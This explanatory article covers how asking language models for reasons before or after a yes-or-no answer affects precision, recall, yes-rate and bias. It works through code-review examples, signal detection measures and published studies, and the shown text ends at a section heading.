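# Asking Language Models to Justify Yes-or-No Answers: Effects on Precision, Recall and Bias toward Yes

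## What it means to ask a model for a yes or no with reasons

A large language model is a program that continues text. When the text is a question with two possible answers, the model works as a binary classifier, a procedure that sorts items into two kinds. Companies use such classifiers to screen messages for unsafe content and to review code, and researchers use them to label documents and to grade the output of other models. The person writing the prompt can ask for the answer alone, or for reasons either before or after the answer. This choice can change the model's answers and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

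Code review supplies a small example. Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers, and a programmer has written this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The question for the model is "Does the code meet the requirement?" The right answer here is no, because if every number in the list is negative, the function returns 0, which is not in the list. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models the same question about more than 700 programming tasks.

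In a label-only prompt, the writer asks only for a yes or no. For this function, the one-word reply might well be "Yes", since the code looks like many correct programs. Prompt writers often state this restriction explicitly. One wording in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) requires the letter of the chosen option "without any explanation or additional text".

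A verdict-first prompt asks for the answer and then an explanation. A model could reply, "Yes. The function goes through the list, keeps the largest value so far and returns it at the end." Jin and Chen's middle condition has this form. Their longest prompt adds a third step, asking the model to repair any code it has rejected.

A reasoning-first prompt reverses the order, having the model reason before it answers, which is generally called chain of thought. The reply might be: "The variable best starts at 0. For the list [-3, -1] no element exceeds 0, so the function returns 0, but the largest number is -1. No." An earlier paper by the same pair, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), tried two such prompts. One had the model list the requirement's obligations, mark each as satisfied or not, and then decide. The other had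 it summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point.

### Why the order matters

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far. One token joins the text, and the next step begins. The loop runs, as *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes it, until a special stop token appears. *CausalFlip* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a prompt x and an output of n tokens comes to:

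P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The verdict is one factor in this product, and its position determines what stands to the right of the bar. With a label-only prompt the verdict comes first and depends on the prompt alone. With a reasoning-first prompt it depends on the prompt and on the reasoning r that the model has just written. Since the model could have written many different pieces of reasoning, the overall chance of a yes is an average over them, each weighted by its own probability:

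P(yes | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r)

In the example, the line about [-3, -1] makes "No" a much more likely continuation. A slip in the reasoning also becomes part of the context, and it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) made this dependence visible in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by calling the model twice. The first call used the cue "Let's think step by step" to produce the reasoning. The second took the question and that reasoning as its prompt and produced the answer.

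With a verdict-first prompt the explanation does not exist yet when the model emits the verdict, so nothing in the explanation can have influenced it. Influence runs the other way, because the verdict is part of the context in which the model writes the explanation. (In arithmetic, reasoning placed after the answer left accuracy about where it was without any, as Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).)

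A request for an explanation appears in the prompt, before anything the model writes, so it can affect even the text that precedes the explanation. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that asked for a label, then the passages of the input that served as evidence, then an explanation. The experiment varied the language of the explanation. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For Hindi items, asking for the explanation in English instead of Hindi changed which passages the model Qwen2.5-7B picked, even though it picked them before writing the explanation. Hiding the chosen passages changed the label in 71.9% of cases under the Hindi instruction and 46.1% under the English one. Switching the explanation language changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

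Any systematic difference between label-only and verdict-first answers must therefore come from the wording of the prompt. A difference between label-only and reasoning-first answers may come from the wording, the reasoning, or both. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the two, using models that played customers deciding about a marketing campaign. In one arm, the model had to answer exactly YES or NO. In the other, it first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, and the experimenters then appended the same cue as in the first arm. Both arms used the same score, the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO at the next token. The instruction to reason also remains in the context, so the paper slightly overstates the isolation when it calls the rationale the only difference between the arms.

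All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Masked diffusion models, a less common design, start from a blank output and fill in its positions in any order. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) found that one such model, LLaDA-8B, settled on its true-or-false verdict within the first few steps, even when prompted to give its justification first.

### Models that reason anyway

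A model may write more than a label even when the prompt asks for only a label. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 models mathematics questions with the instruction to show no working under any circumstances. A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, though not every long reply contained reasoning, and mathematics questions call for working more than most yes-or-no questions do. To keep replies to a label, experimenters can write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off a few tokens later.

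Judging tasks show a similar gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked models which of two responses was better and told them to reply with exactly one character. On a benchmark of technical questions, three judges from the Qwen3 family would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. Depending on the judge, up to 5.5% of replies began with one letter and then gave reasoning that ended in the other, so researchers have to decide in advance which verdict counts.

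Many recent models also reason by default. Whatever the prompt asks for, they write a block of reasoning between special markers before answering. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared such models with reasoning on and off, which they call Think On and Think Off. To turn reasoning off, they began the reply with an empty pair of thinking markers, so the model went straight to the classification. For models that don't reason by default, they created the Think On condition by asking for reasoning in the prompt.

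That trick requires control over the start of the reply. Users of commercial models mostly depend on the developer to provide a setting that turns reasoning off. By November 2026, according to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accepted requests with reasoning turned off. Anthropic's documentation shows that support varies among its own models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error when a request disables thinking. Sonnet 5.5 does too, but another setting removes its up-front thinking at all but the highest effort levels. The smaller Haiku 5.5 allows thinking to be disabled at all but the highest effort levels. When a model's reasoning can't be turned off, a label-only prompt in effect gives a reasoning-first classifier, with the reasoning hidden from the user or in a separate part of the reply.

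### Counting the answers

To measure a classifier, a researcher needs items whose true class is known and must choose which class is positive, meaning the one the classifier is meant to find. Each answer then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive is a positive item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a positive item that it misses. A false positive is a negative item that it flags, and a true negative is a negative item that it does not flag.

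The counts below come from Jin and Chen's label-only condition. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the 164 Python tasks of the HumanEval benchmark. Each task had one correct solution and one with a deliberate bug.

| | Code is correct | Code is defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 121 | 4 | 125 |
| Model answers no | 43 | 160 | 203 |
| Total | 164 | 164 | 328 |

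Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so a yes flags an item as correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, which is 121 of 125, or 96.8%. Recall is the share of positive items that the model flags, which is 121 of 164, or 73.8%. The false positive rate is the share of negative items that the model flags. The same 4 false positives that lower precision are divided here by the 164 negative items, which gives 2.4%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 281 of 328, or 85.7%.

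The yes-rate is the share of items for which the model answers "yes". Here it is 125 of 328, or 38.1%, although the correct answer was "yes" for half the programs. Answering "no" more often than the facts warrant is a negative bias, and answering "yes" too often is an affirmative bias. One table cannot establish that the model has either bias in general. GPT-4o may favor the word "no", or it may tend to judge code defective, in which case it would answer "yes" too often when asked "Does the code contain a defect?"

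Suppose the team running the review wants to catch bugs. The positive class is now defective code, and the model flags an item by answering *no*. The 328 answers are the same, but precision is now 160 of 203, or 78.8%, recall is 160 of 164, or 97.6%, and the false positive rate is 43 of 164, or 26.2%. The same answers that made the model look cautious at finding good code make it look overeager at finding bad code. Only the accuracy and the yes-rate stay the same, because neither depends on which class is positive.

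Other checkers reverse the question, so that yes marks a fault. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026), a small model had to answer yes if any part of a text lacked support in the supplied facts. It answered yes to 12 of 1,026 texts. Eleven of those answers were correct, a precision of 92%, but the model missed 704 unsupported texts, so recall was 1.5%. The same model did very well when it answered in the output format it had learned, so the result reflects this particular prompt and is weak evidence about yes-or-no questions in general. Some classifiers use other words instead of yes and no. Chegini and colleagues' classifiers choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe", or between "PASS" and "FAIL" when they check an answer for made-up content, and the positive class is the unsafe or failing item.

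Interpreting a change in the yes-rate requires knowing whether yes means that the model found a problem or that it found none. A push toward yes makes a model flag more texts when it is asked whether a text contains unsupported content, but flag fewer programs for bugs when it is asked whether a program is correct.

### Where the answers go, and what is at issue

Which error matters more depends on the use. In a safety filter, a false positive blocks an ordinary user's harmless query. Chegini and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks 10% of harmless queries, and say the tolerable rate in practice is often below 1%. To reach such a rate, engineers usually set a threshold on a score, such as the probability of "Unsafe", and the system flags items that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall.

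LLM judges, models that grade or check the output of another model or a person, are used mainly to compare systems, where consistency matters a good deal. The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) normally gave an explanation before their verdict. When the researchers removed the explanation, consistency generally fell on the easier items. On the harder ones, many weaker judges got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. In text annotation, the labels become data for a later analysis, so a bias toward one label distorts every total computed from them. Behavioural evaluations treat a yes or a no as evidence about the model, such as its moral judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that an apparent difference in values means nothing if asking in an equivalent format would reverse it.

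People often ask for reasons hoping to get better answers, but there is only modest evidence that this helps outside mathematics and logic. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 110 papers and found that average performance on tasks other than mathematical, symbolic and logical ones was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

Averages like these can also hide a trade between the two kinds of error. If GPT-4o had answered yes to 20 more of the correct programs in the table and to 20 more of the defective ones, its accuracy would still be 85.7%, but it would have approved 24 buggy programs instead of 4. It would answer yes more often without being any better at telling good code from bad. Asking for reasons might make the model better at separating the two kinds of item, or it might only make one answer more likely. One description of the effect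 is that the model answers yes more often, with higher precision and lower recall. Whether those three changes can occur together depends on which answer flags an item.

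## How precision, recall and the share of yes answers constrain one another

Suppose first that "yes" marks an item as positive. An equation then links precision, recall, the yes-rate and the prevalence, which is the share of all items that really are positive.

Take N items with prevalence π. There are πN positive items, and a model with recall R flags RπN of them. These make up a share P, the precision, of all the items it flags, so it flags RπN / P items in total. Dividing by N gives the share of items flagged:

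yes-rate = prevalence × recall / precision

The equation holds for any classifier that gets at least one yes right. For GPT-4o's code reviews, where half the programs were correct, it gives a share of yes answers of 0.5 × 0.738 / 0.968 = 0.381, which matches the share found by counting the answers. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026) derives the same formula for tools that search software documents and checks it against published results. One tool had to find 41 true links among 931 possible pairs of requirements, a prevalence of 4.4%. It flagged 43.1% of the pairs, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10.1%. Solving the equation for prevalence gives 0.431 × 0.101 / 1, which is also 4.4%.

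On a fixed set of items, prevalence is constant, so higher precision and lower recall each reduce the yes-rate. Berry compares two imaginary tools at a prevalence of 10%. The one with 100% recall and 50% precision flags 20% of its input, and the one with 90% recall and 70% precision flags 12.9%. When yes marks the positive class, no model or prompt can therefore produce more yes answers, higher precision and lower recall together. If a model says yes more often and a larger share of those answers is right, it has found more of the positive items, so its recall has risen.

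The equation also implies that the yes-rate equals the prevalence exactly when precision equals recall, so a model with higher precision than recall answers yes to fewer items than are actually positive. Because recall cannot exceed 1, precision cannot exceed the prevalence divided by the yes-rate. If half the items are positive and a model answers yes to 60% of all items, its precision is at most 83.3%.

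Papers often report precision, recall and accuracy but leave out the yes-rate. A reader can recover it, because those three figures determine the prevalence:

prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) used a label-only prompt to ask GPT-4o-mini whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. Precision was 91.4%, recall 87.7% and accuracy 85.8%, which implies that about 69% of the sentences were acceptable and that the model said yes to about 66%. With another version of the prompt, which included a warning that wrongly rejecting a sentence was worse than wrongly accepting one, recall rose to 92.9% and precision fell to 86.9%, which implies that the model said yes to about 74%.

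### When no marks the positive class

All three changes can occur together if the model flags an item by answering no. Suppose we ask a model "Does the code meet the requirement?" about 100 defective and 100 good programs, with the aim of finding the defective ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Defective programs flagged | Good programs flagged | Precision | Recall | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
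| First prompt | 80 | 30 | 72.7% | 80% | 45% |
| Second prompt | 65 | 10 | 86.7% | 65% | 62.5% |

With the second prompt the model answers no 75 times instead of 110. It misses 15 more defects and wrongly rejects 20 fewer good programs. The equation still gives the share of items flagged, but this is now the share of *no* answers:

yes-rate = 1 − prevalence × recall / precision

Higher precision with lower recall now forces the yes-rate up. The combination that was impossible before has become the only one available.

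If the same reviewer treats good code as the positive class, precision falls from 77.8% to 72% and recall rises from 70% to 90%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that such a swap turns recall into recall for the other class, which many papers report anyway, but turns precision into the share of unflagged items that are negative, which few people would call precision.

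### When the measures average over both classes

Some researchers compute precision and recall twice, once with each answer as the positive class, and average the two values of each to get macro precision and macro recall. The equation doesn't apply to these averages, because each combines a value for yes with a value for no.

Suppose a test set has 80 items whose true answer is yes and 20 whose true answer is no. With one prompt, a model answers yes to 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20. With another, it answers yes to 79 of the 80 and 12 of the 20.

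| | Precision of yes | Precision of no | Macro precision | Macro recall | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 60 of 65 | 15 of 35 | 67.6% | 75% | 65% |
| Second prompt | 79 of 91 | 8 of 9 | 87.9% | 69.4% | 91% |

The rise in macro precision comes entirely from the no answers. With the second prompt, the model answers no only 9 times, and 8 of those answers are right, compared with 15 of 35 before. The precision of its yes answers drops from 92.3% to 86.8%. Macro recall falls because the model now correctly answers no on only 8 of the 20 items where no is the right answer, down from 15, and the average gives those 20 items as much weight as the other 80. Ordinary accuracy rises from 75% to 87%.

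Macro precision and the yes-rate can rise while macro recall falls, even when the two classes are the same size. With 100 items of each kind, a model could go from 75 right and 25 wrong yes answers to 100 right and 55 wrong. Macro precision would rise from 75% to 82.3%, macro recall would fall from 75% to 72.5%, and the yes-rate would rise from 50% to 77.5%.

Collot and colleagues recommend macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, as the main measure for choosing an LLM judge. It does not depend on prevalence or on which class is positive. By this measure, the second prompt in the table is worse, despite its higher accuracy and macro precision.

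### When unreadable replies drop out of the yes-rate

A model asked to reason may reach its length limit before it gives a verdict, or write something that is neither a yes nor a no. A researcher may count such a reply to a positive item as a miss, which lowers recall, but compute the yes-rate only from replies that contain a yes or a no. The two measures then cover different sets of replies, so the equation relating them no longer applies.

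In this example, yes again marks the positive class, and there are 100 positive and 100 negative items. A label-only prompt gives 200 readable replies, including 70 correct and 30 wrong yes answers, so precision is 70%, recall is 70% and the yes-rate is 50%. A reasoning-first prompt leaves 30 replies to positive items and 30 replies to negative items unreadable. The readable replies include 64 correct and 16 wrong yes answers. Precision rises to 80%, while recall, measured over all 100 positive items, falls to 64%. The yes-rate, measured over the 140 readable replies, rises to 57.1%, although the model gave 20 fewer yes answers.

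The puzzle disappears when the yes-rate and recall are calculated over the same items. Over all 200 items, the yes-rate is 40%, which matches the equation. Over the 140 items with readable replies, the yes-rate is 57.1%, but recall also rises, to 91.4% (64 of 70).

Losses on this scale occur even without reasoning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether something probable is also possible, with reasoning turned off where they could. They counted replies that did not begin with yes or no as wrong. Such replies made up less than 2% of the total for most models, but 61.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On one group of negated questions, that model's listed yes-rate was 37.8%, apparently as a share of all replies. The model almost never answered no, even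 where no was correct, so its yes-rate among replies that began with yes or no would be close to 100%.

### Discrimination and caution

Arithmetic can show that a pattern is possible, but not whether the model has become better at telling the two kinds of item apart or just less likely to answer yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, can measure these two changes separately.

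The theory assumes that each item gives the classifier some amount of evidence that the item is positive, and that the classifier flags the item if this amount exceeds a threshold. The amount varies from item to item, following one bell curve for positive items and another, overlapping curve for negative items. For language models, this is a way to summarize answers and doesn't require such curves to exist inside the model.

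Let H be the hit rate, which is another name for recall, and F the false alarm rate, another name for the false positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

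The first, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the centers of the two curves. A value of 0 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A positive c means a bias against flagging. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the centers are 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation above the center of the negative items. The hit rate is then 93.3% and the false alarm rate 30.9%, so d′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and c = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5.

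Textbooks on signal detection theory use "yes" for the response that flags an item, whatever word the classifier produces. Swapping the positive class reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′. For GPT-4o's code reviews, d′ is 2.61 either way. c is 0.67 when correct code is the positive class, which means caution about approving code, and −0.67 when defective code is the positive class, which means readiness to reject it.

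For the invented code reviews, in which no marks a defect, the calculation runs as follows:

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Second prompt | 0.39 | −1.28 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

By these measures, the model was better at telling defective programs from correct ones with the second prompt, and its threshold for calling a program defective was also higher.

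The extra caution alone would have produced the pattern. If d′ had stayed at 1.37 while c rose to 0.45, the model would have flagged about 59 defective programs and 13 good ones. Precision would have risen from 72.7% to 82.1%, recall would have fallen from 80% to 59%, and the yes-rate would have risen from 45% to 64%. Better discrimination accounts only for the further gain, to 86.7% precision and 65% recall.

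When d′ is positive and the two curves are normal with equal spread, raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall. Precision rises as the ratio of false alarms to hits, F/H, falls. A higher threshold reduces both, but it reduces false alarms by a larger proportion. On a normal curve, the further the threshold is above the center, the larger the share of the remaining items that each small increase removes. The threshold is always further above the center of the negative items than above that of the positive ones. Higher precision with lower recall is therefore not evidence of better judgement, because any such classifier produces this pattern when it becomes more cautious.

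A judge with higher precision can even be worse at discriminating. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for safety violations among 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The first had a precision of 32% and a recall of 76%, and the second had a precision of 41% and a recall of 57%. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, was 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second. J can fall just because a judge flags fewer responses, but d′, calculated from the counts, was also lower for the second judge, at 1.60 compared with 1.76. The second judge was much more cautious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling violations from acceptable responses.

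Prompts often mainly change how readily a model says yes. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities, counting a refusal as a flag. The average c, which is higher when a model flags less readily, was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models moved in the same direction. Effects on d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and varied between models. Unlike a plain request for reasons, however, these prompts told the models how to treat risky requests. Three of the models received only 28 to 30 requests each.

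A direct warning against wrong yes answers can also fail. In the grammar task of Yoon and colleagues, the warning against wrong rejections worked largely as intended. In values reconstructed from their figures, c fell from −0.13 to −0.49, while d′ changed little, from 2.06 to 1.95. Under the opposite warning, against wrongly accepting a sentence, GPT-4o-mini's yes-rate rose slightly, to about 68%, when it should have fallen, and precision did not change.

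### What the two numbers leave open

A change in the threshold c can reflect caution about the items or just a preference for one answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated the two by reversing the question. They described physical situations, such as a person using a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked whether using the tool was wise. Reversed versions asked, for example, whether it was a mistake, so that "no" became the answer in favor of acting. A preference for the word "no" makes a model appear more cautious about acting under the original wording and less cautious under the reversed one. Averaging the thresholds from the two wordings cancels this preference and leaves the caution about acting.

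Dong and colleagues tested 16 models in this way. In four of them, the apparent caution came mostly from a preference for "no". The other twelve remained cautious after the correction.

The assumption of equal spread is harder to check because, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, testing it takes more than a single pair of hit and false alarm rates. If the assumption is false, d′ changes even when only the threshold moves. Researchers can test it by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds. If the curves are normal, the points form a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal and a lower slope if the positive items vary more. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for three small models, and below 1 in all 42 conditions. That experiment used the probability a model gave its own answer to separate right answers from wrong ones,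 so it is only indirect evidence about yes-or-no classification.

The apparent improvement in the code reviews may still not be real. The line through the two prompts' points has a slope of 0.60, well within Cacioli's range. If a model's evidence varied that much more for defective programs than for good ones, the model could have produced both results by raising its threshold, without getting better at telling the programs apart. The increase in d′ from 1.37 to 1.67 is evidence of better judgement only if the evidence varies about equally for both kinds of program.

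In a small sample, a model may catch every positive item or raise no false alarms, which makes z infinite for that rate. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items in each class, before computing the rates.

### The same behaviour at a different prevalence

Hit and false alarm rates describe what a classifier does with each kind of item. Precision also depends on how many items of each kind there are:

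precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

In the code review example, half the programs were defective. If the model treated each kind of program exactly as before but defects were rarer, precision would fall steeply:

| Share of programs that are defective | Precision, first prompt | Precision, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| 10% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

Recall stays at 80% and 65% throughout, and d′ and c do not change either. When only one program in a hundred is defective, even the second prompt produces about 15 false alarms for every defect it finds.

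Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of prevalence on precision with a detector that scanned stock-index futures prices for jumps caused by official economic announcements. Precision was 100% on dates from the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement. It was 91% on the first Fridays of the month, where prevalence was 82%, and 18.3% on a wider range of business days, where prevalence was 10.5%. The detector's hit rate also differed, from 90% on the meeting dates to about two thirds in the other two groups, but that explains little of the drop in precision. The 100% precision on meeting dates doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms, because there were no negative items to flag.

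If the items change between prompts, precision and the yes-rate can also rise while recall falls, which is impossible on a fixed set. Suppose yes marks the positive class and a model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% on a set with 50% positive items. Its precision is 72.7% and its yes-rate is 55%. With another prompt, on a set with 80% positive items, recall is 75% and the false positive rate is still 30%. Precision is now 90.9% and the yes-rate is 66%, although the model has become slightly worse. Prompts therefore have to be compared on the same items, and dropping the unreadable replies from only one condition leaves the two conditions with different items.

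## Yes and no biases when no reasons are requested

A model may lean toward yes or no even when it isn't asked for reasons. To measure how asking for reasons changes its answers, a researcher needs to know how often the model answers yes when prompted for only a label, and how far that rate is from how often yes is correct.

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. The most common explanation is that agreeing is polite and some respondents defer to whoever wrote the questions. People may also hear "yes" more often than "no" and fall back on the more familiar answer. If so, language models should lean toward yes too, because they learn from text that people wrote.

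In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical and found a bias toward yes, low accuracy and unstable answers. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested whether the bias extended to logic. A typical problem stated that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, added that Jane isn't watching a show, and asked whether it follows that John is reading a book. Other versions stated that these things were possible, or that they were certain. Yes was the correct answer to half of the 24,000 questions. For each question, Wang and Shi divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

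Across ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), answers leaned toward yes for the plain statements and slightly less so for statements about possibility. For statements about certainty, they leaned toward no. Wang and Shi found no such lean in 710 answers from people. They suggest that it comes from the models' architecture or training, but they did not test this.

Later studies have also found biases toward both yes and no. The direction depends on the model, the wording of the question and the form of the answer, so a researcher can't assume that a model starts out biased toward yes. The three main ways to check are to balance the questions, reverse them, or replace the answer words.

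### Balancing the questions

The simplest check uses a set of questions for which yes is correct exactly half the time. Any surplus of yes or no answers is then a bias:

bias = (yes answers − no answers) / questions

The result ranges from −1, for a model that always says no, to +1, for one that always says yes. When a yes answer flags an item, the result equals H + F − 1, where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. It is zero exactly when the threshold measure c is zero, and otherwise has the opposite sign to c.

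Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, applied this measure to 16 open-weight models from four families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. One set of 2,100 questions asked about properties of things, such as whether an iguana, or a trolley, basks in the sun. Another set of 2,056 questions gave a sentence of context first. One stated that Chao is making Yan's job easier and asked whether Chao is helping Yan. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and counted the more probable one as the answer, so the models didn't write any text.

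When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward yes on the property questions, and three of the four leaned toward no on the questions with context. Adding a short instruction and two worked examples, one for each answer, reduced the bias in every family except MPT, whose slight lean toward yes on the property questions became a lean toward no. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased than the versions without that training, by an average of 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the questions and prompt.

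Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human yes bias is probably social, because models that learn only from text don't reproduce it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the models' training text differs a good deal from the speech children hear.

They also tried to remove the bias. Their more successful method runs the model on a sample of balanced questions and computes half the gap between the average scores of the two answers:

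k = ½ (average log P(yes) − average log P(no))

On new questions, the method subtracts k from the score for yes and adds it to the score for no, which makes the two averages about equal. (The paper's description has the signs reversed, which would double the gap.) The adjustment eliminated nearly all of the average bias, though it overcorrected slightly in two of the four combinations of question set and prompt. Average accuracy rose by 1% to 7% of its previous value.

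The correction shifts every question by the same amount, so it improves accuracy only by moving the threshold, without making the model better at telling yes cases from no cases. The method also assumes that half the answers should be yes. If a team computed k from a stream of messages in which only one in ten is unsafe, the correction would make the model flag far too many messages.

A cruder method measures the probabilities the model gives "Yes" and "No" when it sees no question, then subtracts them from the scores. It overcorrected in three of the four combinations, once leaving a bias about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. The method should have worked if the models just preferred one word. Its failure suggests that much of the bias depends on what the questions are about and how the prompt presents them.

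In the logic benchmark of Hasan and colleagues, where models mostly answered directly, the bias varied widely, from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Even two models from the same developer had opposite biases, with Claude Opus 4.7 favoring no (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoring yes (+0.10). They computed the bias as accuracy on questions where yes is correct minus accuracy on questions where no is correct, which is equivalent to the formula above on a balanced set.

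The smallest Qwen3 model accepted almost every conclusion, though its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for a sign of weak reasoning. On questions without a negation, it was right 99.7% of the time when the conclusion followed and 3% of the time when it did not.

### Reversing the question

A balanced set of questions can show that a model answers yes too often, but not whether it favors the word "yes" or too readily accepts the claims in the questions. Reversed questions, which Dong and colleagues used to correct their thresholds, help distinguish these two causes.

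Suppose a model reads 100 contract clauses and answers yes to "Is this clause valid?" for 40 of them. If it is consistent, it will answer yes to "Is this clause void?" for the other 60. It may be too suspicious of the clauses, but it doesn't favor yes or no. If it answers yes to only 40 again, it favors no, because it has answered no to both questions for at least 20 clauses. Half of a consistent model's answers to the two questions are always yes, however many clauses it considers valid.

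Braun used reversed questions to look for acquiescence in five models. The models did seven classification tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish, all on legal texts. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In other wordings, it answered a yes-or-no question about the first option: whether a clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees.

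In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when asked plain yes-or-no questions than with the neutral wording, with increases ranging from 31% to 203%. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 with the neutral wording and 2,145 times when it had to answer yes or no. For Mistral-Small-24B, correct rejections rose by 181% and wrong ones by 49%.

In English, rejections clearly rose, but Braun's counts don't support the conclusion that the models lean toward "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Under the "disagree" wording, "no" means accepting the first option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had *rejected* that option under the neutral wording. Most of the models had rarely rejected it, so almost any number of "no" answers would look like an increase.

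Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" wordings avoids this problem. These are the shares of "no" answers in English, calculated from Braun's counts:

| Model | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

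A consistent model would say "no" 50% of the time across the two questions (last column). Four of the five models said it less often, so they leaned toward "yes". The lean was clearest in Llama-3.3-70B, which said "no" to 62% of the statements when asked whether it agreed, but "yes" to 92% when asked whether it disagreed.

The order of the options may also have contributed to the rise in rejections. The neutral wording always named the same option first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would pick it less often once the question no longer listed both. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rejected the first option more than twice as often in German when it had to answer yes or no, but 29% less often in Polish.

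Reversal works only if the model treats the new question as the opposite of the old one. Hasan and colleagues worded their negated questions in two ways. Some used "incorrect" or "invalid" ("Is it incorrect that…?"), and others used "not correct" or "not valid" ("Is it not correct that…?"). The right answer was the same for both wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and got 78.5% right, but it answered yes to 84.5% of those with "not correct" or "not valid" and got 17.5% right.

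In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that she won?" usually invites the listener to confirm that she won. The model may have read the question this way instead of literally, so the extra yes answers are poor evidence of a bias toward yes. Of the 29 models, 25 did worse with the separate "not". Using a clear opposite, such as "void" for "valid", is a safer way to reverse a question than adding "not".

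### Replacing the words yes and no

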